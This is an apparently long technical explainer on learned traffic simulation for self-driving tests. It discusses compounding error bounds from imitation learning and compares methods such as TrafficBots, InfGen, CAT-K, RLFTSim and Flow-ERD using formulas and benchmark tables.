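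The data has no personality labels, so the model has to learn personalities itself. During training, one encoder infers a personality from the entire recording, including the future, and another predicts it from the history alone. A penalty keeps the two encoders' outputs close together. When the future is unknown, the simulator samples a personality from the second encoder's output.

Choosing the destination is harder than it looks. Many forecasters use a "goal", meaning the last recorded position. But if the recording ends while a car is waiting at a red light, its goal is the stop line, and the model can learn that the car stopped because it had arrived. Zhang and colleagues instead extend the recorded path along the map to a place the driver was probably heading for. They tested both choices by changing one part of TrafficBots at a time:

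| Version | minADE, future unknown | Average distance from recording, future known | Vehicles that collide | Vehicles that stop for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed destination and personality | 1.49 m | 0.80 m | 11.5% | 19.1% |
| No destination | 1.53 m | 0.74 m | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| No personality | 1.66 m | 1.29 m | 13.6% | 19.2% |
| New personality at every step | 1.81 m | 0.49 m | 12.8% | 19.5% |
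| Goal in place of destination | 1.47 m | 0.78 m | 12.3% | 20.2% |
| Goal kept after the agent reaches it | 1.57 m | 0.79 m | 15.1% | 23.3% |

In the last three columns, the model has a personality inferred from the full recording. Using the goal improved the minADE slightly but made collisions and needless stops more common, so better accuracy again did not mean better driving. The differences are small, except when the agent kept its goal after reaching it.

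Drawing a new personality at every step gave the best reconstruction of recorded scenes but the worst forecasts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model can use a changing personality to store the recorded path itself, so it learns less about driving. This result supports keeping the personality fixed, but it doesn't cleanly test whether lasting intentions make traffic more realistic. The destination contributed very little by any of these measures.

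Giving each simulated driver a fixed destination and personality did not make TrafficBots a leading simulator. A later version scored 0.6988 on the 2024 realism score, compared with 0.7591 for SMART, which models neither explicitly. Eight-second rollouts may be too short for lasting traits to matter much. In longer rollouts, a fixed trait could become a problem if a driver would have changed plans, for example because of a blocked road.

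Another way to make a driving style last is to train it into the network. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of KiGRAS to prefer fast, comfortable or collision-free driving. Fine-tuning for speed raised the average speed from 5.2 to 5.7 metres per second and the collision rate from 0.80% to 0.97%. A style stored in the network can't drift during a rollout, but each new style needs its own training.

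### Decisions that depend on the future

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) argue in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* that intentions are a reason to give up step-by-step generation. Although physical motion depends on the past, a decision can depend on the future that someone intends. For example, a driver may move into the right-hand lane now because of an exit 500 metres ahead. The next state then has the distribution p(s₁ | s₀, s_T), which depends on the final state s_T as well as the present state s₀. Their planner, Diffuser, therefore generates all the steps of a plan at once and can fill in a path between a fixed start and a fixed end.

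The argument is right about decisions, but it doesn't rule out step-by-step models. The driver already intends to take the exit, so a simulator can supply that intention as an ordinary input, as TrafficBots does. The chain rule still holds, with the destination as an extra condition in every factor. Diffuser is more flexible because a user can impose a condition on any future moment, including kinds of condition that the model never had as an input in training. With a step-by-step model, the user must either supply the destination from the start or search through many samples for one that ends in the right place.

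What a driver intends can also differ from what happens. A driver who means to take an exit may miss it because a lorry is in the way. A simulator that treats the recorded endpoint as the driver's intention makes the same mistake as in the red-light case.

Diffuser also executes only the first action of its plan, then observes the new state and generates a complete new plan from fresh noise. Only the goal or reward that the user supplied carries over, so when the model replans this often, the lasting intention comes from that input and not from predicting the whole trajectory at once.

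## Why errors grow during a rollout

A model with a one-second memory starts a rollout from recorded motion. After one simulated second, its entire input is motion it generated itself. If that motion differs from real driving, the model has to predict from situations unlike those in its training data. Researchers call this difference in inputs, or covariates, covariate shift.

Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-ERD*, set out the mismatch in two formulas. Write Hₜ for the recorded history up to step t, and Ĥₜ for a history that contains the model's own output. Teacher forcing minimises

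loss = −Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁ | Hₜ)

but a rollout draws each new scene from

p(sₜ₊₁ | Ĥₜ)

Training and rollout use the same network, but the loss does not constrain its output for a simulated history Ĥₜ that is unlike any recorded one.

Errors compound during a rollout because each prediction becomes part of the next input. If a simulated car drifts half a metre to the left of its lane's centre, for example, the model may move it further left, because recorded cars in that position were often changing lanes or passing a cyclist. The next prediction then starts from a car that is even further left. Each prediction is sensible given its input, yet the car ends up somewhere the driver had no reason to go. If it ends up with two wheels on the kerb, the model has had hardly any recorded examples from which to learn what a driver does next.

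### The quadratic bound

How fast can it grow? The classic answer comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to act from an expert's recorded behaviour. Here the expert is the human driver. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for ordinary training worsens with the square of the rollout's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as follows, with e for the model's error rate per step and T for the number of steps:

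cost of the model's rollout ≤ cost of the human's + eT²

A simple argument leads to it:

1. Until its first mistake, the model has made the same moves as the human, so it has met only situations from human driving. Its error rate there is e.
2. The chance that it makes a first mistake somewhere in T steps is at most e + e + … + e = eT.
3. After that mistake it may be anywhere, and e tells us nothing about how it behaves. In the worst case, every step costs the maximum of 1, for a total of at most T.
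4. The extra cost is therefore at most eT × T.

The argument assumes that the model and the human start from the same scenes and face the same physics, and that the penalty for each step lies between 0 and 1. Any move that differs from the human's, however slightly, counts as a mistake. The average rate of these mistakes, e, is measured on new human driving, so a low error on the training clips isn't enough. The result is so pessimistic because the argument assumes nothing about whether the model can recover from a mistake.

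The pessimism is sometimes justified. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen of a model that learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, which is teacher forcing. When it runs on its own output, the expected number of wrong items is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / (4e) + 1/2

If a mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel it, an error rate of 0.1% per item leads to about 3 wrong items out of 80 and about 200 out of 800.

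### When mistakes wear off

The growth can be linear if a mistake does only limited damage. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. They then show that

cost of the model's rollout ≤ cost of the human's + u × e′ × T

The proof compares rollouts in which the model drives for the first k steps and the human drives the rest. Going from k − 1 to k switches only step k from the human to the model. This raises the cost only if the model gets that move wrong, and then by at most u. Adding up these increases over all T steps gives the bound.

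The error bound is quadratic without recovery and linear with it, but the two bounds use different error rates. The quadratic bound uses e, the model's error rate in situations from human driving, while the linear bound uses e′, its error rate in the situations that its own driving creates. A road where mistakes are easy to recover from keeps u small but doesn't make e′ small. A model that scores well on recorded histories could still have a high e′, and nobody can measure e′ without running the model. DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, therefore collects the expert's answers in situations that the model has reached.

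An example shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a simulated car has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering an unfamiliar state, and each step in such a state adds a penalty of 1. If the car never recovers, the chance that it is in an unfamiliar state at step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and the expected total penalty is the sum of these chances over all steps.

| What happens after a mistake | Unfamiliar steps out of 80 | Unfamiliar steps out of 800 |
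|---|---|---|
| The car never recovers | 3.2 | 250 |
| It has a 10% chance of recovering at each step | 0.7 | 7.8 |
| It recovers immediately | 0.08 | 0.8 |

At ten steps a second, the columns represent rollouts of 8 and 80 seconds. Without recovery, the rollout that is ten times as long has 79 times as many bad steps. The bound eT² allows 6.4 bad steps in the shorter rollout and 640 in the longer one, partly because it also counts the steps before the mistake as bad.

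The middle row is probably the most useful for traffic. At least over long rollouts, a car that recovers from a mistake in about a second on average behaves much more like one that recovers immediately than one that never recovers. Which row applies depends on the mistake, because the recorded data has plenty of examples of cars returning from slightly off the centre of their lane but none of cars recovering from an overlap with another car.

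### Other cars and the shape of the road

The bounds apply to one learner in a fixed world, but a traffic model moves dozens of agents, and each agent's output becomes part of the others' input. If 50 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake per step, at least one makes a mistake in 4.9% of steps and in 98% of 8-second rollouts. If the whole scene were treated as one learner, the quadratic bound would be useless because the maximum number of bad steps it gives would exceed the number of steps in the rollout.

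Most of these mistakes stay local. A cyclist's wobble, for example, doesn't affect a car two streets away. But some spread even when no other road user makes a mistake. If the hatchback brakes for no reason, the van behind it should brake too. An error count for the van would not register a mistake, because braking was the correct response, even though the hatchback should never have braked.

In a safety test, some of the covariate shift comes from the software under test rather than the traffic model. The software may leave odd gaps or hesitate where no recorded driver did. The agents around it then face unfamiliar situations from the first seconds, even if their own earlier moves were accurate.

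The bounds also count wrong moves without asking how far each one takes the car. Let dₜ be the car's distance from where it should be, and suppose each step multiplies this distance by a and adds a new error b:

dₜ₊₁ = a × dₜ + b

If b is 1 centimetre, how the deviation grows depends almost entirely on a. If the driver steers back towards the lane's centre and a is 0.9, the deviation levels off at 10 centimetres. If a is 1, it reaches 80 centimetres after 80 steps and 8 metres after 800. If a is 1.05, it reaches 9.7 metres after 80 steps.

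Real roads contain all three cases. Lane keeping damps a sideways error. An uncorrected heading error makes the sideways error grow at a steady rate. At 15 metres per second, a car pointing one degree off course drifts 26 centimetres sideways every second, or 2.1 metres in eight seconds. A fork amplifies an error because half a metre can decide which exit the car takes. Dense traffic can also amplify an error, when each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front.

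### Newer results, with different assumptions

Two lines of recent theory suggest opposite conclusions about whether a longer horizon hurts imitation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes 2024 work by Foster and colleagues, who found that a longer horizon need not hurt at all if training minimises the log-loss. This is the cross-entropy loss that Trajeglish and SMART use.

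The result is consistent with the quadratic bound because it uses a different measure of error. Ross and Bagnell fix the error per step and analyze how it adds up over T steps. Foster and colleagues measure how far the model's distribution over whole trajectories is from the expert's. Keeping this whole-trajectory error small is much harder than keeping the per-step error small, since a model that errs in 0.1% of steps goes wrong somewhere in 7.7% of 80-step trajectories and 55% of 800-step ones. Foster and colleagues argue that log-loss training can do this without needing more recorded trajectories as the trajectories get longer.

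Counting any difference from the driver's action as a mistake works when actions come from a finite list, but Simchowitz and colleagues show why it fails for continuous actions. A model that predicts 12.01 metres per second when the driver chose 12.00 has made a mistake by this definition, and a continuous model does this at almost every step. They give a simple class of functions that a model can learn to within 1/n from n examples, while its rate of exact matches remains zero. The per-step error rate e is then 1, so neither the quadratic bound nor the log-loss result gives a useful guarantee.

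The guarantee still fails if we measure the size of the error instead. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which a smooth, deterministic expert controls a stable system, in which the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially. They prove that every smooth, deterministic imitator can still have an error that grows over T steps at least in proportion to 1.05^T times its training error, up to a ceiling. For 80 steps, 1.05^T is about 50. Adding the same amount of random noise in every state doesn't help, and neither does a cleverer way of learning from the same recordings.

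The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same controls. Each system has an expert whose actions keep it steady but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't show which system the imitator is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't imitate the expert. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore makes large errors in one of the systems.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to traffic simulation. The proof requires unknown dynamics, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that if the dynamics were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that keep the system stable. In a traffic simulator, the dynamics of the simulated cars are known, because the simulator places each car at the position the model outputs. The unknown part is the ego vehicle's software, which reacts to the traffic in ways the traffic model can't predict.

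Human driving also varies more than the expert behavior in the proof. Another theorem in the same paper shows that ordinary imitation largely avoids compounding error if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough. Half a million recorded scenes should partly meet this condition for small deviations, because they include many drivers who drift in their lanes and correct themselves, but they cover large deviations much less well.

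A finite list of motion tokens makes exact matches possible again, but replacing a continuous action with the nearest token introduces a rounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can itself compound exponentially in their worst case. Trajeglish's correction for rounding errors doesn't help here because it relies on a recorded path, which a rollout doesn't have.

### Executing several actions at a time

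The impossibility result applies only to simple policies. One way around it is action chunking, where the policy predicts several actions and carries them all out before taking a new observation. In traffic simulation, this means using a longer update interval.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested this effect on one of their hard systems. Ordinary imitation of single actions built up a large error. A diffusion model that predicted one action at a time did better, and carrying out 4 or 8 actions per call improved the results further. Random controls and no control at all had larger errors at first, but eventually did better than every learned policy because the system was stable when left alone, so their errors didn't accumulate. Because the system was built to be hard to imitate, the test shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

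*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies for the same problem, chunking and more exploratory demonstrations. Chunking can help because later actions in a chunk don't respond to the deviation that earlier ones caused. This breaks the loop in which an error produces a bad input, which leads to a bigger error. In a stable system, the deviation also fades while the chunk runs.

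A car's position on the road isn't stable in this sense, because a car pointing slightly off course keeps drifting until someone steers. A long chunk leaves that drift uncorrected and delays the response to the ego vehicle. The theory therefore gives some support to update intervals longer than a tenth of a second, but it doesn't clearly support eight-second ones.

### Do whole-trajectory predictors escape?

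A fixed-horizon predictor has no covariate shift within its first prediction, because it doesn't take its own output as input until the next call. Its error still grows with lead time. If its estimate of the hatchback's acceleration is off by 0.2 metres per second squared, the predicted position is wrong by 10 centimetres after one second and by 6.4 metres after eight. The growth is quadratic here too, but it comes from a single constant error in acceleration rather than from one mistake causing another.

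The recording is only one of several realistic futures, so much of the distance between it and a prediction isn't a mistake. Position error that rises over time is therefore poor evidence of compounding error, for either design. Evidence of compounding would have to show that the later motion looks less like real driving, whichever course it takes.

Covariate shift can begin with the second call to the model, and most simulators make that call long before the rollout ends. Flow-ERD predicts 2 seconds of motion at a time but executes only the first half second, so it makes 16 calls in an 8-second rollout, as many as SMART. Hwang and colleagues treat covariate shift as a central problem for their model, even though it predicts several seconds at once.

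Fewer calls help only if they lead to fewer mistakes per second. In the example without recovery, a car with a 0.1% risk of a mistake at each of 80 steps spends an average of 0.32 seconds of an 8-second rollout in unfamiliar states. If the simulator instead makes 16 calls, each with a 0.5% risk because it covers five times as much motion, the average is almost the same, at 0.33 seconds.

The type of output may matter as much as the horizon. Hwang and colleagues argue that tokens limit the damage from feedback, because every token is a movement that some real road user made. A model with continuous outputs can make a car slide sideways, and the slide then becomes part of the model's next input. Flow-ERD uses continuous outputs but passes them through a simple motion formula for each type of agent. The formulas ignore sideways commands for cars and bicycles but allow them for pedestrians. Only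 the resulting positions go back into the history.

### Thirty seconds and beyond

Eight-second simulations are too short to reveal much of this error growth, and developers have begun to run longer ones. *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation* (Yang, Tan and Krähenbühl, 2025) presents InfGen, a model that starts from about one second of recorded traffic and generates 30 more seconds. InfGen builds on SMART, has about 11 million parameters and is trained on the usual 9.1-second clips.

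Over 30 seconds, a problem appears that has little to do with bad driving. The original cars drive away, the ego vehicle reaches streets where the recording placed nobody, and the scene empties. InfGen therefore alternates between moving agents and changing which agents are there. Every half second it does the following:

1. It draws a motion token for each agent, along with a control token that either keeps the agent or removes it.
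2. It draws another control token, which either adds an agent or ends the step.
3. If it adds one, it picks a square on a 3-metre grid within 75 metres of the ego vehicle, and then one of 120 headings. It then returns to step 2, taking the newcomer into account.

Removing agents is as necessary as adding them. In a test on 5% of the validation scenes, Yang and colleagues replaced the model's control over removal with a rule that deleted only agents that had gone out of range. The combined realism score fell from 0.6674 to 0.6328, with the largest loss in the interaction features.

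Such rollouts are hard to judge because few simulated cars have a recorded counterpart after 20 seconds. Yang and colleagues slide an 8-second window along the rollout and compare the behaviour in each window with the distribution over the whole validation set. They also compare the number of agents with the number in real traffic. InfGen's agent count was off by 8.1 on average, against 12.0 for SMART, and its error grew about half as fast. The combined scores were much closer, at 0.6606 for InfGen and 0.6519 for SMART.

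Realism fell gradually over the 30 seconds for both models, and more slowly for InfGen. Compounding error may not be the only cause, because at least three things happen at once. Scenes empty out, and the ego vehicle often drives off the edge of Waymo's maps within 30 seconds. InfGen also makes mistakes when it adds cars, placing them on the road's edge or leaving them standing in a traffic lane, where they disrupt other cars.

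One experiment partly separates these causes. Yang and colleagues switched off arrivals and removals and let each model move the original agents for 30 seconds. InfGen scored 0.7432, SMART 0.7428, and CAT-K, a version of SMART with further training on its own rollouts, 0.7316. If compounding error were the main cause at this length, CAT-K should have had a clear lead.

But the measure may be too blunt to show it. Xiao and colleagues, who built RosettaSim, the structured autoregressive model of June 2026, object that comparing every scene with the whole validation set penalises a motorway scene for being faster than average. They tested 63 variants of two simulators on ordinary 8-second rollouts and found that speed and acceleration scores based on the whole validation set were negatively correlated with the standard WOSAC scores. The objection also applies to the results for SceneDiffuser++,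 the diffusion model for whole trips, because they rely on comparisons with the full validation set.

Their alternative finds the recorded scenes most similar to each window and compares the window with those. Its overall correlation with the standard scores was 0.83, against 0.74 for the older approach. They combine the resulting behaviour score with a score for the numbers of agents entering and leaving. On 31.1-second rollouts, the results were:

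| Model | Entering and leaving | Behaviour | Collision feature | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RosettaSim | 0.7846 | 0.7414 | 0.8786 | 0.7624 |
| SMART | 0.7175 | 0.7602 | 0.9628 | 0.7383 |
| CAT-K | 0.7191 | 0.7581 | 0.9602 | 0.7381 |
| InfGen | 0.7637 | 0.6973 | 0.8461 | 0.7290 |

InfGen ranks last on this measure, although it ranked first on the one its own developers designed. This ranking warrants the same caution, because RosettaSim's developers designed the measure and their model ranks first on it.

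Compared with their own first windows, SMART's and CAT-K's scores dropped sharply, InfGen's declined gradually, and RosettaSim's held steady or improved slightly. SMART's average can be high despite its steep decline if its early scores are high enough. Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to scenes that no longer resemble real traffic.

A scene that loses agents over time can score higher as a result. Both teams' measures include the distance at which agents enter, and a third of real arrivals fall in the outermost distance band. Xiao and colleagues calculate that a model whose arrivals all fall in that band would score 0.3371, while one that reproduced the real distribution perfectly would score about 0.157. SMART and CAT-K both scored exactly 0.3371 in InfGen's evaluation. Xiao and colleagues report these distance scores but leave them out of the combined result.

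RosettaSim's stability also depends partly on rules outside the network. The simulator deletes any agent that leaves the visible map or makes a physically impossible move, such as an extreme acceleration. The second rule removes some of the worst errors before they can spread, so the evidence for the model's stability leaves those errors out. Without the removal rules, the model kept adding agents until the scene collapsed. Xiao and colleagues also sample from only the five most probable motion tokens in long rollouts, as SMART does, but from the top 48 in the 8-second benchmark.

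None of these results shows errors growing explosively, as they would in the theoretical worst case, but 30 seconds is short for a drive. Yang and colleagues count only runs of more than five minutes as realistic trips, and expect accumulated error to be a critical bottleneck in longer simulations. Their example is a busy junction where traffic from different directions takes turns, so a driver's next move depends on events much earlier in the rollout. Five minutes is 600 half-second steps. If a simulated car had a 0.1% chance of entering an unfamiliar state at each step and never recovered, it would spend an average of 3% of a 30-second rollout in such states, and 25% of a five-minute one.

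## Training a model on its own rollouts

A model that makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations needs training in them, and running the model can generate as many as needed. But the recorded data doesn't include the correct moves for these situations. If a rollout puts a car half a metre to the left of its recorded position, the recording only shows what the driver did from the original position, so training has no correct move to compare with the model's.

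### Where the missing answers might come from

Ross and colleagues' DAgger gets the answers from an expert, in rounds:

1. Run the current model and save the situations it reaches.
2. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier training data, retrain the model on everything, and return to step 1.

For simulated traffic, the expert would have to be a human driver. A scene can have up to 128 agents, each making 16 choices, so one pass through the training scenes could require almost a billion answers from human drivers. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) consider this infeasible in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*.

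Data as Demonstrator, a 2015 method by Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, pairs each simulated state with the recorded state one step later and trains the model to move from one to the other. If the simulated hatchback has drifted half a metre left, the target is the move that takes it to the real hatchback's next position. This is reasonable for small errors. But if the simulated hatchback drove straight through a junction where the real one turned left, the target soon becomes a jump across the kerb.

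TrafficSim, a simulator from 2021, trains through the simulation. A rollout is one long calculation, so the training procedure can work out how a small change to an early move would have changed every later position. For network parameters θ, a first simulated state s₁ and a loss L₂ at the second step,

dL₂/dθ = ∂L₂/∂θ + (∂L₂/∂s₁) × (ds₁/dθ)

The last term passes the error at the second step back to the first move. It exists only if each step is a smooth function of the previous one, so the model can't choose its moves by ordinary sampling from a list of tokens.

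Training with this backward link can also teach a model the wrong thing. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) trained trajectory predictors for the ego vehicle with and without the link, at update intervals of 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds. Each model trained with the link had its lowest collision rate at the interval used in its training, while the models trained without it generalized better to shorter intervals they had not trained with. The researchers suspect that the link lets a model adjust an early move to make the next state easy to predict from, which doesn't help it learn to recover from a bad one.

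### Noise in place of mistakes

Trajeglish's noisy tokens are a cheap form of Data as Demonstrator. When Philion and colleagues convert a recorded path into tokens, they sometimes choose a token other than the nearest one, with probability

q(c) ∝ exp(−d(c)/τ)

where d(c) is how far from the recorded position token c would leave the agent, and τ sets the amount of noise. The training target is then the token that leads back to the recording. SMART has a similar option that chooses evenly among the few nearest tokens, but its target is the next noisy token, so it doesn't demonstrate a correction.

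Neither kind of noise improved WOSAC results much, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because the noise does not depend on the model. Suppose a model tends to take bends too wide. Its errors all point the same way and add up over several steps, while the noise scatters the car around the recorded path. Training then includes many deviations that the model would never produce and too few wide turns.

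Their experiments fit this explanation. They fine-tuned one trained SMART model in many ways and scored each version on 880 validation scenes. The original model scored 0.7581. Fine-tuning with Trajeglish's noise lowered the score to 0.7562 with the five nearest tokens as candidates and to 0.7401 with the 32 nearest. Drawing from the same candidates using the model's own probabilities gave 0.7596 and 0.7526, respectively.

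### CAT-K line by line

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, Closest Among Top-K or CAT-K, builds its detours out of moves the model might really make, but keeps them close enough to the recording for the recording to remain a sensible target. It runs as follows:

1. Train the model in the usual way, on recorded histories.
2. Choose a recorded scene and place every agent in its recorded starting state.
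3. Feed the simulated history to the model, which gives each of the 2,048 tokens a probability for each agent.
4. Keep the K most probable tokens.
5. Carry out whichever of these leaves the agent closest to its recorded position one step later.
6. Search all 2,048 tokens for the one that would have left the agent closest to that position, and save it as the target.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the scene ends, always continuing from where the last move led.
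8. Adjust the network to make the saved targets more probable, using the usual cross-entropy loss, and return to step 2.

Write f(sₜ, c) for the state that token c leads to from the simulated state sₜ, ŝₜ₊₁ for the recorded state one step later, and d for the distance between them. Then

carried out: cₜ = the c among the K likeliest that minimises d(f(sₜ, c), ŝₜ₊₁)

target: ĉₜ = the c in the whole list that minimises d(f(sₜ, c), ŝₜ₊₁)

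The two lines differ only in which tokens they search. If the best token is among the K most likely, the agent executes it and stays on the recorded path. The agent leaves that path only when the model gave the best token a low probability, and those are the cases where the model needs more training.

### One step with five tokens

Suppose the list has only five tokens, which move the hatchback forward by different distances in half a second. In the recording the driver is braking gently and covers 5.1 metres, but the model expects the car to keep its speed or accelerate. With K = 3:

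| Token | Model's probability | Distance from recorded position | Among the three likeliest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 5% | 0.6 m | No |
| 5.0 m | 10% | 0.1 m | No |
| 5.5 m | 30% | 0.4 m | Yes |
| 6.0 m | 35% | 0.9 m | Yes |
| 6.5 m | 20% | 1.4 m | Yes |

The simulator carries out the 5.5-metre token, the closest of the three. The target is the 5.0-metre token, so the loss for this step is −log 0.10, or about 2.3.

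CAT-K differs from teacher forcing at the next step, when the real hatchback covers another 4.7 metres and reaches 9.8 metres. The simulated one is at 5.5 metres and needs to cover 4.3, so its target is the 4.5-metre token. Under teacher forcing, it would have been at 5.0 metres and needed 4.8, so its target would again have been the 5.0-metre token. CAT-K has therefore produced a training example that isn't in the recording, in which a driver has braked late and has to brake harder.

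### From K = 1 to the whole vocabulary

With K = 1, step 5 has no choice, and the car always makes the model's most probable move. In the example it would advance 6.0 metres, and nothing would stop it from moving further away from the recording at every step. With K equal to the whole vocabulary, the carried-out token is always the target, and CAT-K becomes ordinary training on the recording. These are the scores on the 880 scenes:

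| Further training | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| On recorded histories (equivalent to K = 2,048) | 0.7590 |
| K = 64 | 0.7602 |
| K = 32 | 0.7616 |
| K = 16 | 0.7604 |
| K = 5 | 0.7423 |
| K = 1 | 0.6361 |
| Random choice among the five likeliest | 0.6478 |

Training the model on its own unconstrained rollouts, with targets that steer it back to the recording, left it much worse than not training on rollouts at all. Even K = 5 made the model worse. The values of K that helped are close to teacher forcing, where departures from the recording are probably short and rare. The best result in the table beats plain extra training by only 0.0026.

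### A small model overtakes a large one

CAT-K took first place on the 2024 version of WOSAC. A SMART model with 7 million parameters scored 0.7702 after CAT-K fine-tuning, against 0.7614 for the 102-million-parameter SMART. The comparison slightly favors the small model, because Zhang and colleagues had also rebuilt its token list and retuned its ordinary training. Before the small model trained on any of its own rollouts, those changes had already raised its score from the published 0.7591 to 0.7671, above the large model's. CAT-K then added 0.0031, which is still more than the 0.0023 that SMART had gained from its extra parameters.

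The same team applied CAT-K to planning, with a model that drives only the ego vehicle and chooses among 16 continuous movements instead of tokens. With K = 3, the collision rate fell from 5.68% to 4.22%, a relative reduction of 25.7%, and the off-road rate fell from 0.53% to 0.35%, a relative reduction of 33.9%. The off-road reduction amounts to about two of the 880 scenes. The choice of K mattered more than it did for traffic simulation. K = 8 raised the collision rate to 7.71%, above the untuned model's 5.68%.

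### When the rollout has taken another route

CAT-K keeps training rollouts close to the recording. In simulation after training, a car might change lanes in 40% of rollouts of a scene in which the recorded driver braked. CAT-K would seldom train the model on the lane change in that scene, although the model could still learn lane changes from scenes where the recorded driver made one.

If the rollout did change lanes, the recording would be a poor target. In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) make this objection to training on distance from the recorded path. When a simulated agent is in a dangerous situation, they argue, returning abruptly to the recorded path may not be the most realistic response. For example, a hatchback that has moved over to avoid a crash shouldn't swerve back into the gap it has just left.

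### Rewarding realism directly

Ahmadi and colleagues replace the target with a reward. RLFTSim lets SMART drive freely, and reinforcement learning then makes rollouts more probable if they raise WOSAC's realism score. The score describes a whole group of rollouts, so the method has to work out what each one contributed. It does this by leaving each rollout out in turn:

rewardᵢ = (average of R₋ⱼ over all j) − R₋ᵢ

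where R₋ᵢ is the group's realism score without rollout i. Suppose four rollouts give leave-one-out scores of 0.74, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.76. The average is 0.75, so the first rollout earns +0.01, because the group is worse without it, and the last earns −0.01. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

One pass through the data raised the test score from 0.7824 to 0.7867. Both figures assume perfect behaviour at traffic lights. Hwang and colleagues list the two models at 0.7814 and 0.7857, which is the same gain. On the validation scenes, rewarding closeness to the recorded path left the score almost unchanged (0.7801, from 0.7804), while rewarding realism raised it to 0.7830. That supports the objection, but realism was both the reward and the measure used to compare the results. The realism score also still compares rollouts with a single recording. It penalises differences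 in timing only lightly, but penalises a manoeuvre with different speeds and gaps more.

R1Sim, the simulator in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, borrows its training method from the language model DeepSeek-R1. It generates a group of rollouts from the same scene and reinforces moves that earn more than the group's average. Where the model is uncertain, it also samples from more tokens, using

K = 16 + (80 − 16) / (1 + e^(−H))

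where H is the entropy of the model's distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Entropy is never negative, so this formula gives values between 48 and 80, and the nominal minimum of 16 never occurs.

The reward at each step is

r = ±exp(−α × distance from the recorded position)

with a minus sign if the agent has collided. R1Sim is therefore still tied to the recording. The formula also has an odd consequence: a crash far from the recorded path costs almost nothing, because the exponential is close to zero there.

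On the 2024 version of the score, R1Sim raised SMART from 0.7591 to 0.7675. Part of this gain probably comes from a better starting model, since R1Sim's own baseline rose only from 0.7654 to 0.7683 on validation scenes. Applying R1Sim to a model already trained with CAT-K changed the score from 0.7687 to 0.7688, so the two methods seem to correct much the same errors.

### Correcting choices at run time

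CRAFT, from *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, freezes the simulator's weights and trains a second network, the evaluator, to judge its moves. The simulator first runs several rollouts from each recorded start. Rules for collisions, road departures, traffic violations and impossible motion then label every agent's behaviour at every step as normal or abnormal. The evaluator learns to score these steps and to rank the better of two rollouts from the same starting scene higher.

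During a simulation, the evaluator looks one step ahead at the candidate moves and changes their probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × evaluator's score)

Suppose the simulator gives the hatchback a 60% chance of holding its speed and a 40% chance of braking, and the evaluator scores holding speed at 0.2 and braking at 0.9. With β = 2, the chance of braking rises to 73%.

With CAT-K as the base simulator, the correction reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, a 31.2% reduction. With SMART as the base, it reduced scenes with a traffic violation by 33.2%. The same detectors found collisions in 5.2% of the recorded scenes, about half the rate in the corrected traffic. The correction increased the time per step from 2 to 77 milliseconds.

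Realism fell sharply, from 0.7647 to 0.7189 with the CAT-K base. CRAFT's developers argue that the realism score favours imitation of incomplete recordings, in which a car may brake for an obstacle that the recording vehicle's sensors couldn't see. Their own figures suggest a simpler reason, that the corrected rollouts were very similar to each other. A simulator with little variety loses points on almost every feature. Before correction, the average rollout was 3.88 metres from the recording and the closest of the set was 1.99 metres away. After correction, these distances were 3.55 and 3.34 metres, so the closest rollout was hardly better than the average one.

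### Distilling a frozen copy

Flow-ERD, the continuous simulator of Hwang and colleagues, replaces the missing expert with a copy of the model frozen after ordinary training. This copy has learned how real traffic moves after a recorded history. Another copy generates motion in closed loop, and a third network is continually trained on that motion. The difference between the frozen copy and the third network shows which way to change the generated motion to make it more like real traffic. No rollout has to match the recorded future, so a lane change is acceptable wherever it is plausible according to the frozen copy.

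The objective is a reverse KL divergence, which measures how much of the model's output would be improbable in real traffic. It heavily penalises motion that real drivers never produce, but hardly penalises the omission of something they do occasionally. A model can therefore do well by dropping the rare manoeuvres. To counter this, the team aims at a flattened version of the real distribution,

target ∝ p(motion)^β

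with β slightly below 1. An exaggerated value of 0.5 would turn a 90/10 split between two manoeuvres into 75/25.

Distillation raised the test score from 0.7845 to 0.7878. It trains the model on only the first two seconds of each rollout. Those two seconds take four model calls, three of which start from the model's own output. The model is therefore not trained on the larger errors that build up later.

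### Keeping to an intention

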